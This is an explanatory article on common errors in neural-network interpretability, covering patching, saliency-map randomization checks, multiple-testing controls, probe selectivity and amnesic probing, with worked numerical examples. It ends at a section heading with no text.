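# Common mistakes in interpreting neural networks: untested causes, explanations fitted to a few examples, ignored reconstruction error and neurons taken as units of meaning

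## What a claim about a network's internals says and how it can be wrong

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. The resulting network often works very well, but it comes with no description of how it works. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to provide one by studying what happens between input and output. Their findings are usually claims about a part of the network, such as that one unit represents the French language or that a group of units makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

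Practical decisions now depend on claims about a network's internals. Google has added probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal numbers, to working deployments of its Gemini models (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers audited the model using a tool that turns internal numbers into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes the growing demand for such tools partly to newer models solving more problems without writing out their reasoning, which means that people who read only the text may catch less. A developer with a mistaken account of its model's internals could release a model it should have held back, or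 look for the cause of an incident in the wrong place.

### The parts of a transformer

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list for the next layer. An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that some part of the network produces on a given input. Activations change with the input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is a single hidden unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

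Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as a passive channel through which the other parts exchange information.

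Those other parts are attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, such as from a noun to a later pronoun. MLP blocks work on one position at a time. Given an input vector x, the block computes h = f(W₁x + b), where W₁ and b are weights and f is a nonlinear function, and then adds W₂h to the residual stream. The entries of h are the transformer's neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, but here it means only an entry of h.

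A feature is a property of the input that researchers say the network represents, such as "this text is in French", but definitions differ. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of activation space, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Other authors include a human-readable meaning in the definition. A paper can therefore report "features" without having shown that they mean anything.

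A feature does not have to correspond to a single neuron. Researchers may propose that it is represented by a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of activations. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 1) on French non-legal text, (1, 3) on English legal text and (4, 4) on French legal text. Both neurons respond to both properties, so neither represents one property alone. But if a₁ and a₂ are the two activations, the combination (3a₁ − a₂)/8 equals 1 on both kinds of French text and 0 on English legal text. Likewise, (3a₂ − a₁)/8 equals 1 on both kinds of legal text and 0 on French non-legal text.

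### Correlation, effect and use

Neuroscientists have long used "represents" loosely. According to a 2017 survey, *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, nearly all uses of "representation" in their field are based on statistical correlation. Researchers can ask for more than correlation in an artificial network, because they can read and overwrite every number in it. They need to distinguish three claims.

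The weakest claim is one of correlation, that the activation rises and falls with X. Observation is enough to establish it. A claim of effect is stronger. It says that changing the activation changes the output, and testing it requires making that change. The strongest is a claim of use, that the network uses this activation to compute X when it runs normally. People who write that a neuron "encodes" a concept often mean use, and readers tend to take it that way even where the evidence is a correlation.

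Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show where the network computes it, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal. Now suppose that overwriting the activations makes the chatbot refuse. This shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other mechanisms may produce the same result, or that the effect will hold under a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals).

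Joshi and colleagues base their scheme on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its top rung holds questions about single cases, such as whether a different activation on this very prompt would have led to a different answer. They hold that claims of this kind remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, since a network, unlike a patient, can be run again on the same input with one number changed. Their doubt is better justified when a claim extends from tested prompts to untested ones, as a claim that a network uses some piece of information does.

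Mueller and colleagues give an example of why it matters which internal mechanism produces a behavior. A model may refuse a request because of an underlying concept of toxicity, or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. The refusals would look identical on many prompts, but one would expect only the toxicity mechanism to carry over safely to new ones.

### Ablation and patching on three neurons

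The standard tests for effect are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand. This invented one scores a short weather report, and a score above zero means "take an umbrella". Its input r is 1 if the report contains the word "rain", its input n is 1 if the report contains the word "no", and each is otherwise 0. Neuron A outputs r − n, or zero if that is negative. Neuron B outputs r. Neuron C always outputs 3. The score is 4A + 0B + 2C − 8.

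| Report | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain today | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| sun today | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| no rain today | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

If every report in a collection reads "rain today" or "sun today", A and B both correlate perfectly with rain, so we cannot distinguish them by observation.

Ablation replaces an activation with zero, a mean or another neutral value to see how the output changes. For "rain today", which has a score of 2, setting A to zero gives 0 + 6 − 8 = −2, and the advice flips. Setting B to zero changes nothing, because B has no weight in the score. Setting C to zero gives 4 + 0 − 8 = −4, the largest change of all, although C has nothing to do with rain. C supplies a constant that the rest of the sum depends on, and it never normally takes the value zero. An effect on the output therefore doesn't by itself show that the network uses the ablated activation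 as information about rain.

Replacing each activation with its mean avoids the problem in this case. If half the reports are "rain today" and half are "sun today", the means are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 3 for C. Mean-ablating A, B or C on "rain today" then gives scores of 0, 2 and 2 respectively, so only A matters. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this slightly more principled than zeroing in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, because zero has no special meaning as an activation.

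They generally prefer activation patching, which takes the replacement value from a run on a different input. Their procedure, carried over to the umbrella network, goes like this:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the respect of interest: "sun today" as the source and "rain today" as the destination.
2. Run the network on the source and save the activations: A = 0, B = 0, C = 3.
3. Run it on the destination, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
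4. Compare the new score with the ordinary score of 2, then repeat for the other neurons.

Patching A gives −2, exactly the score for "sun today". Patching B or C leaves the score at 2. Mueller and colleagues write the size of such a change as an indirect effect,

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where m is the output measure, x the input, z the part under test, z₁ its natural value and z₂ the substitute; "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. For A the indirect effect is 2 − (−2) = 4. For B and C it is zero.

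One can also patch the other way, running "sun today" and inserting values from "rain today". Setting A to 1 then raises the score from −2 to 2. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Spoiling a good run shows whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while repairing a spoiled run shows whether it is sufficient to restore it.

Spoiling A and repairing A lead to the same conclusion here, but the two tests can disagree. If we add a neuron D that duplicates A, and the score depends on the larger of the two, spoiling A alone does nothing because D still equals 1. A researcher who ran only that test would call A irrelevant, yet repairing A alone restores the full score. If the score depended on the smaller of A and D, spoiling A would flip the advice and repairing it alone would do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these arrangements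 as OR and AND gates and note that both can occur in real transformers.

Patching also picks up only what differs between the two inputs. One of their examples compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the parts that distinguish the two politicians but misses any part that represents that the answer must be a country, because that part behaves the same in both runs. The same problem arises in the umbrella network. Someone who patches only between "rain today" and "sun today" will wrongly conclude, from sound causal evidence, that A detects the mention of rain. A is zero for the report "no rain today". Neuron B tracks the word, and the score does not depend on B.

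### Four mistakes

A researcher studying neuron B could easily make the mistake of claiming, without a valid causal test, that it has an effect or that the network uses it. Mueller and colleagues warn that probing can return many false positives because parts of a network often correlate with a concept without helping to produce the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) criticises the more general habit of treating hypotheses as conclusions. For example, a hypothetical team might train a probe that predicts a noun's gender from layer 10 of a translation model with 97 per cent accuracy, and then announce that layer 10 chooses the articles. An intervention corrects this mistake only if it tests the claim being made, as the zeroing of C showed.

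An explanation can also fit the handful of examples someone looked at and fail on the rest. Researchers often begin with the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, because these are quick to find. Suppose the top twenty sentences all mention ships, so researchers label the neuron "ships", but the hundred thousand sentences that activate it moderately have only the past tense in common. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, the strongest examples are correlational evidence and let people project their own concepts onto the network. A label needs testing on inputs that weren't used to choose it, including inputs where it predicts no activation.

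An explanation can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Nobody can take in an activation vector with thousands of entries, so researchers use something simpler, such as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which is what a sparse autoencoder produces, or a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that supposedly carries out the behaviour. The network computes with the real activation, x, but the explanation covers only the simplified version, x̂, and so omits the reconstruction error, x − x̂. Even a small error can be important, because its size measures how much of the activation is missing, not how much the missing part matters. For example, a description might reproduce 95 per cent of the variation in a bank chatbot's activations, including the topic and tone of every letter, while the other 5 per cent holds the account number. For a circuit, the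 corresponding measure is faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

The fourth mistake is to assume, without evidence, that single neurons are the units of meaning. Neurons are convenient to study because they come with the network, their number is finite, and a researcher can test them one at a time. But Mueller and colleagues report that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If a researcher sees an activation of 3 on French text and names the unit "the French neuron", the name doesn't explain why the unit also responds to English contracts. One proposed reason for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Any choice of unit is a hypothesis,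 including the choice to use directions instead of neurons. There are infinitely many directions, and finding one usually means learning extra parameters that are not part of the network. Some features also don't fit a single direction. For example, Mueller and colleagues cite work in which the days of the week lie on a circle.

### Why the mistakes occur together

One cause of false findings is the number of parts in a network. GPT-2 small, a much-studied language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 36,864 neurons in its MLP blocks. If researchers test each neuron against a property that has nothing to do with the network, using a threshold that one in a thousand passes by chance, about 37 will pass. Testing groups of neurons makes the problem far worse, because n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study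 in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it images of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The 2025 paper argues that interpretability is susceptible to similar false discoveries.

People are also quick to see patterns. Joshi and colleagues compare this to topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts words into clusters, in which a human label can impose meaning on an arbitrary grouping. Someone who has already settled on "ships" as an explanation is less inclined to test another, such as the past tense.

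Researchers have no set of true labels for neurons, like the labelled test pictures that reveal an image classifier's errors, so they have nothing to check a neuron's label against. This also makes it easier for one mistake to lead to others. A label drawn from twenty examples makes the neuron look like a natural unit and a causal test seem unnecessary, and researchers don't measure what the label leaves unexplained because the explanation already seems complete.

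In a randomized control, researchers run the same analysis where they know the structure they are looking for is absent, such as in an untrained network with random weights. If the analysis produces an equally convincing explanation there, it no longer supports the explanation of the trained network.

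## Saliency maps that look the same for an untrained network

The best-known randomized control in interpretability exposed a problem with saliency maps. A saliency map is a picture with the same shape as the image given to a classifier, and the value at each pixel is meant to show how much that pixel mattered to the score of some class, such as "tabby cat". Researchers have used such maps on medical scans, where a doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis was based on the tumour or on a mark in the corner of the film.

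### How to compute a map

The simplest version is the gradient map,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where x is the image and S is the class score. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. The computation starts at the score and works back to the pixels, layer by layer. Most of the classifiers discussed here use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron with a negative input passes no gradient back, because a tiny change to that input would not change its output.

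Gradient maps are usually speckled and hard to read. Guided Backpropagation, a method from 2014, gives much cleaner pictures by adding one rule: at every ReLU it also discards any gradient that is negative. If f is the neuron's activation and R is the gradient arriving from the layer above, then the neuron passes back

- R if f > 0, and otherwise 0, for the gradient map;
- R if f > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0, for Guided Backpropagation.

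Suppose a pixel feeds two active neurons, each with weight 1. One raises the score by 2 per unit of activation and the other lowers it by 3. The gradient for the pixel is 2 − 3 = −1, so brightening it lowers the score. Guided Backpropagation drops the −3 and returns 2, which has the wrong sign. The resulting map looks cleaner, but it no longer shows the derivative of the score.

### Randomizing the weights

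Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They took Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output end to the input, recomputing the maps at each step. In a separate test, they randomized one layer at a time. They also used smaller networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing.

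The researchers measured how similar two maps were using the rank correlation between pixel values, computed once with signs and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares means, variances and covariances patch by patch, and a correlation between summaries of local edge directions. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

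The gradient map changed when the weights were randomized, and so did the map from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse heatmap. The Guided Backpropagation map did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomized. Neither did the map from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps before and after complete randomization were virtually indistinguishable.

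Two other methods gave a mixed result. One multiplies the gradient by the input. The other, Integrated Gradients, first averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With both methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomized, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Someone who looks only at magnitudes, which is easy to do with many published heatmaps, would see a bird throughout.

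Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 per cent of the labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of properly trained networks. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of a digit as positive evidence even though the network had not learned to tell digits apart.

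### Why the edges appear anyway

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to some of these maps without using a classifier. An untrained convolutional network can behave in a similar way because it applies the same small filters to every part of the image.

In a simple example, a network has one filter, which computes twice each pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. The weights 2 and −1 are arbitrary. On a row of eight pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, the filter's responses are 1, 1, 1, −3, 5, 5, 5. ReLU turns the −3 into zero, and the network's score is the sum of the rest. Ignoring the two ends of the row, the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1 for pixels inside either flat stretch, and −1 and 2 for the two pixels at the edge. The edge stands out because it is the only place where the pattern of active and inactive neurons changes. Adebayo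 and colleagues derived the same effect for a two-dimensional image and a single 3 × 3 filter.

In that small network every neuron adds to the score, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to discard and gives the same map as the gradient. The two methods give different maps in a deeper random network, which has both positive and negative weights above the filters. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, for a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image whichever class is chosen, while the gradient map tends to pure noise.

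In the proof, a random filter is active on a patch of the image only if it points at least slightly in the patch's direction. The active filters vary randomly in all other directions, so their average looks like the patch. Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive gradients, so it adds these filters together and reproduces the patch. The ordinary gradient adds about half of them and subtracts the other half, so the patch cancels out. Small filters also help, because reconstructing a small patch takes far fewer random filters than reconstructing a whole picture. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

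Their theorem is about random weights, but they saw related behaviour in VGG-16, a trained classifier. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network called it a busby (a tall fur hat). The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed, so it could not have explained why the network switched answers.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that people naturally look at edges, so a map of edges will match a viewer's idea of what is important even if it is unrelated to the model. They cite one experiment in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which the maps helped only weakly.

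### Can the test itself mislead?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the result. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, and an ImageNet photograph often has a single object in the middle. A correct map for the trained network highlights that object. A map for a random network may reasonably highlight it too, because there is little else to respond to. If the two maps match, the cause may be the task and not a fault in the saliency method.

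So they built tasks in which the right map should look different for trained and untrained networks. In one, each input joined two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the group of classes that included the espresso. A network that has learned this task can ignore the baboon. They trained one to about 77 per cent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation passed this test. Like the gradient map, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one.

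This shows that "independent of the model" was too strong. It also fits what Nie and colleagues had found in VGG-16. Trained convolutional layers filtered background out of the Guided Backpropagation map, but training the layers above them made almost no difference. The method seems to show which patches get through the early layers, but much less about how the network then chooses a class. However, Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps that they judged by eye. On an ordinary photograph, a viewer still could not tell from the map whether the network had been trained.

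A different complaint comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They argue that researchers should not use the test to rank methods, because noise does best on it. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance between patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated static have an expected covariance of zero, which makes the score very low. A method that ignored the network and printed static would therefore get excellent marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, so some of the gradient map's success may come from its being noisy.

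They also point out that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers ignore the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake matter. Large activations also tend to stay influential after randomization. They prove that when the activations in one group are at least ten times those in another group of equal size, random weights have at most about a 3 per cent chance of letting the small ones outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones. In ResNet-34, which has connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomizing a single layer left the 1,000 class scores clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should change little. But this objection no longer applies at the end of the procedure, when no learned weights remain, and Guided Backpropagation failed there too.

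Binder and colleagues then ran an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 most highlighted regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation did better than the gradient map. This is some evidence in its favour, but perhaps weaker than it appears, because blurring removes edges and a plain edge detector would probably also find good places to blur.

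Neither reply rejects the principle behind the test. Binder and colleagues would keep it as a yes-or-no check, which seems right. A map that stays the same when every weight changes cannot explain the weights, but passing the test does not rule out that a map is noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomization, as the analysis by Nie and colleagues would suggest. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repaired versions of the test, one that averages over samples to reduce noise and one that avoids biased similarity scores. Researchers still use the original. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it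 to a new kind of image classifier.

### A dead salmon in a language model

Numerical findings need the same control as pictures. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, is the source of the dead-salmon scan. A typical brain scan has about 130,000 voxels, or small cubes of tissue. The usual analysis tests each one, so about 130 would pass a one-in-a-thousand threshold by chance. Science News' *Trawling the brain* reported that no active regions remained when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

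*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, but gives it random weights, so the network has learned no English. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then took the principal components of these averages, the directions in which the averages vary most, and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

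A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real relationship. If the researchers test 20 components in each of 12 layers, they run 240 tests. Even if none of the components is related to sentiment, 240 × 0.05 = 12 will be significant at the 0.05 level on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁴⁰, or more than 99.999 per cent. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough for significance, although it accounts for little more than 1 per cent of the variation in the labels.

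The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here becomes 0.05/240, or about 0.0002, and a correlation must reach about 0.21 to pass. The chance of any false positive across the 240 tests is then at most 5 per cent. The weak correlations in random BERT would probably not pass.

The probe's success may well survive a correction for multiple tests, because it need not be due to chance. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it. "Dreadful" and "superb" start as different random vectors, and the average over a sentence keeps traces of both, so a probe can learn which traces go with bad reviews. Its accuracy is then above chance, and more data will only make the result more significant. The correction only helps to decide whether the effect is zero, so it is more useful to compare the effect's size with that of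 the same effect in random networks.

To make that comparison, the paper's researchers trained probes on ordinary BERT and on 100 copies with fresh random weights. If k of the B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1),

so with 100 copies the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. It would be rash to conclude that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. What fails is the inference from "far above chance" to "learned". When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed significantly ahead.

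In a third experiment, they used a small language model, Pythia-160m, and tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which tokens enter the network, and randomized only the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and about 38 per cent could still be predicted after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but the embeddings already contained much of the geographic information.

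### Which control answers which question

Random weights are only one way to remove a structure. The right choice depends on the claim:

| Control | What stays in place | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | Does the finding depend on anything the network learned? |
| A network trained on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and the ability to memorize | Does it depend on the real relation between inputs and labels? |
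| Random weights in some layers only | Whatever the other layers learned | What do those layers contribute? |
| A random rotation of one layer's activations | All the information in that layer | Does it depend on the individual neurons? |
| A partly trained copy | Whatever the network had learned by then | When in training does it appear? |
| Shuffled labels in the analysis alone | The network under study | Could the analysis have fitted noise? |

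A rotation replaces each activation with a weighted mixture of all of them, and is exactly reversible. Adjusting a linear probe's weights can compensate for the rotation, so the probe's accuracy should barely change. A claim that one neuron detects French should no longer hold, because that neuron's activation is now spread across the whole layer. If the rotated units look just as meaningful as the original neurons, there is no special reason to treat the neurons as the units of meaning.

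Several of these controls take no more compute than running the network once, but a badly chosen one can mislead. If the sentiment labels were shuffled before training a probe on a BERT with random weights, the probe's accuracy would be about 50 per cent. A probe trained on the true labels would easily beat that, and a researcher who ran no other control might report that the random network had learned to recognize a good review.

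## Probes that find information the network does not use

When a probe does much better on a trained network than on randomized copies, training must have made the property easier to extract. This does not show whether the network uses the property, because the probe is a separate program whose output never goes back into the network.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language model represents parts of speech. She runs tagged sentences through the model, keeping its weights fixed, and saves the activation vector h at each word. She then trains a linear classifier on most of the sentences,

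p = softmax(Ah + b),

where A has one row of weights for each tag, b is a list of constants and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. She measures accuracy on the sentences she held back. With only two classes, the probe reduces to a single direction w. It computes w·h and answers "noun" if the result is above a threshold.

High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the values in h can predict the tag. The later layers may use the same weighted sum, a different one, or none, as with neuron B in the umbrella network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies inferring what a network computes from what a probe can extract as a mismatch between the claim and the quantity measured.

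### Random tags for every word

Many researchers use a small MLP as the probe, in case the network stores a property in a form that no weighted sum can extract. But a more flexible probe can also learn more by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

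Their remedy is a control task. They gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the 45 real ones. If "love" drew "preposition", it was a preposition in every sentence. A probe can only learn such tags by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their percentages for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

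| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on meaningless ones. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 per cent) but more selective (31.4), so the first layer's higher accuracy may come from words being easier to identify there.

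*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a trivial memory exercise unlike natural language, because each word always has the same tag, whereas "love" in real English can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity also assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that one probe looked the least selective by this measure and the most selective by another. The network's activations carry word identity, so they also contribute to success on random tags.

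Researchers still use the method, with controls that suit the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. The researchers therefore made controls by shuffling the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat their controls. But even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

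### Tense in a task that does not need it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 of them. Because tense never varied, it could not help the networks choose an answer. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of networks for tense.

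The probes did almost equally well after both kinds of training, with a gap of under two points for all four network designs. With the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, accuracy was 82.4 per cent after ordinary training and 82.2 per cent after past-tense training, against 50 per cent for guessing. The probes could not have relied on memorized verbs, because their training and test sentences used different verbs.

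Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probing accuracy fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, but again it hardly depended on whether tense had varied in the training data.

They also made an artificial task in which the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded it less well. This suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information. If so, large models may carry a great deal of it.

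### Removing a property and running the model again

To test whether a particular network uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing whatever the probe reads and seeing how the model then performs:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation. For one direction w of length 1, the new activation is h′ = h − (w·h)w. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then w·h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), for which w·h′ = 0.
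3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe does no better than always choosing the commonest label.
4. Feed the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure its performance.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing the same number of random directions.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). If removing random directions damages the model's performance as much as removing the directions that encode the property, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the property.

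Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 entries. BERT had to predict each word in a text, with the words visible in the input. It got 94 per cent right before they removed anything.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Commonest label (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
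| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that is present but unused. A probe identified them in BERT about 25 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Removing information about broad parts of speech hurt them a lot. In some sentences, BERT then chose words of the wrong part of speech, replacing "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

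Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only six properties and raw accuracy is misleadingly high for the name types, where always guessing the most common label scores 86 per cent. If we rank the properties by the probe's margin over the most common label, the rank correlation with lost word accuracy is 0.77. Ranking them by the number of directions removed gives exactly the same order as ranking them by lost word accuracy, so the table cannot show which property matters most, and Elazar and colleagues do not claim that it does.

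BERT does use information about phrase boundaries in some of its layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words and removed this information from the middle layers, word prediction got somewhat worse. BERT may have finished using the boundaries by the last layer.

### Collateral damage and incomplete removal

Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of an activation, whatever those directions represent. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, random removal did more damage than INLP. BERT got 8.7 per cent of words right after INLP removed grammatical relations, compared with 4.7 per cent after random removal. Under this test, a property counts as used only if removing it does more damage than random removal, so the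 result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

They then tried two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. LEACE provably removes all the information about a property that a linear probe could read. For grammatical relations, each method removed 41 directions. Word accuracy fell from 94.1 to 79.5 per cent with mean projection and to 86.8 per cent with LEACE, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them appears to lower accuracy by 85, 15 or 7 points, depending on the method.

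Removing random directions is also a weak control for these methods. Directions between class averages probably carry much more of the variation in the activations than random ones, so removing them could reduce accuracy more even if the model used them for something else. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. In the 2025 experiment, accuracy for grammatical relations recovered to 96.8 per cent after mean projection but only 87.1 per cent after INLP. The first figure is above BERT's original score, so the retraining must have done more than make up for the missing property.

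Removal can also leave some of the property behind, because these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed the broad part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so BERT had largely rebuilt the information. If removal doesn't reduce performance, the model may not need the property, or it may still have it in another form.

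### Ranking units with the probe that judges them

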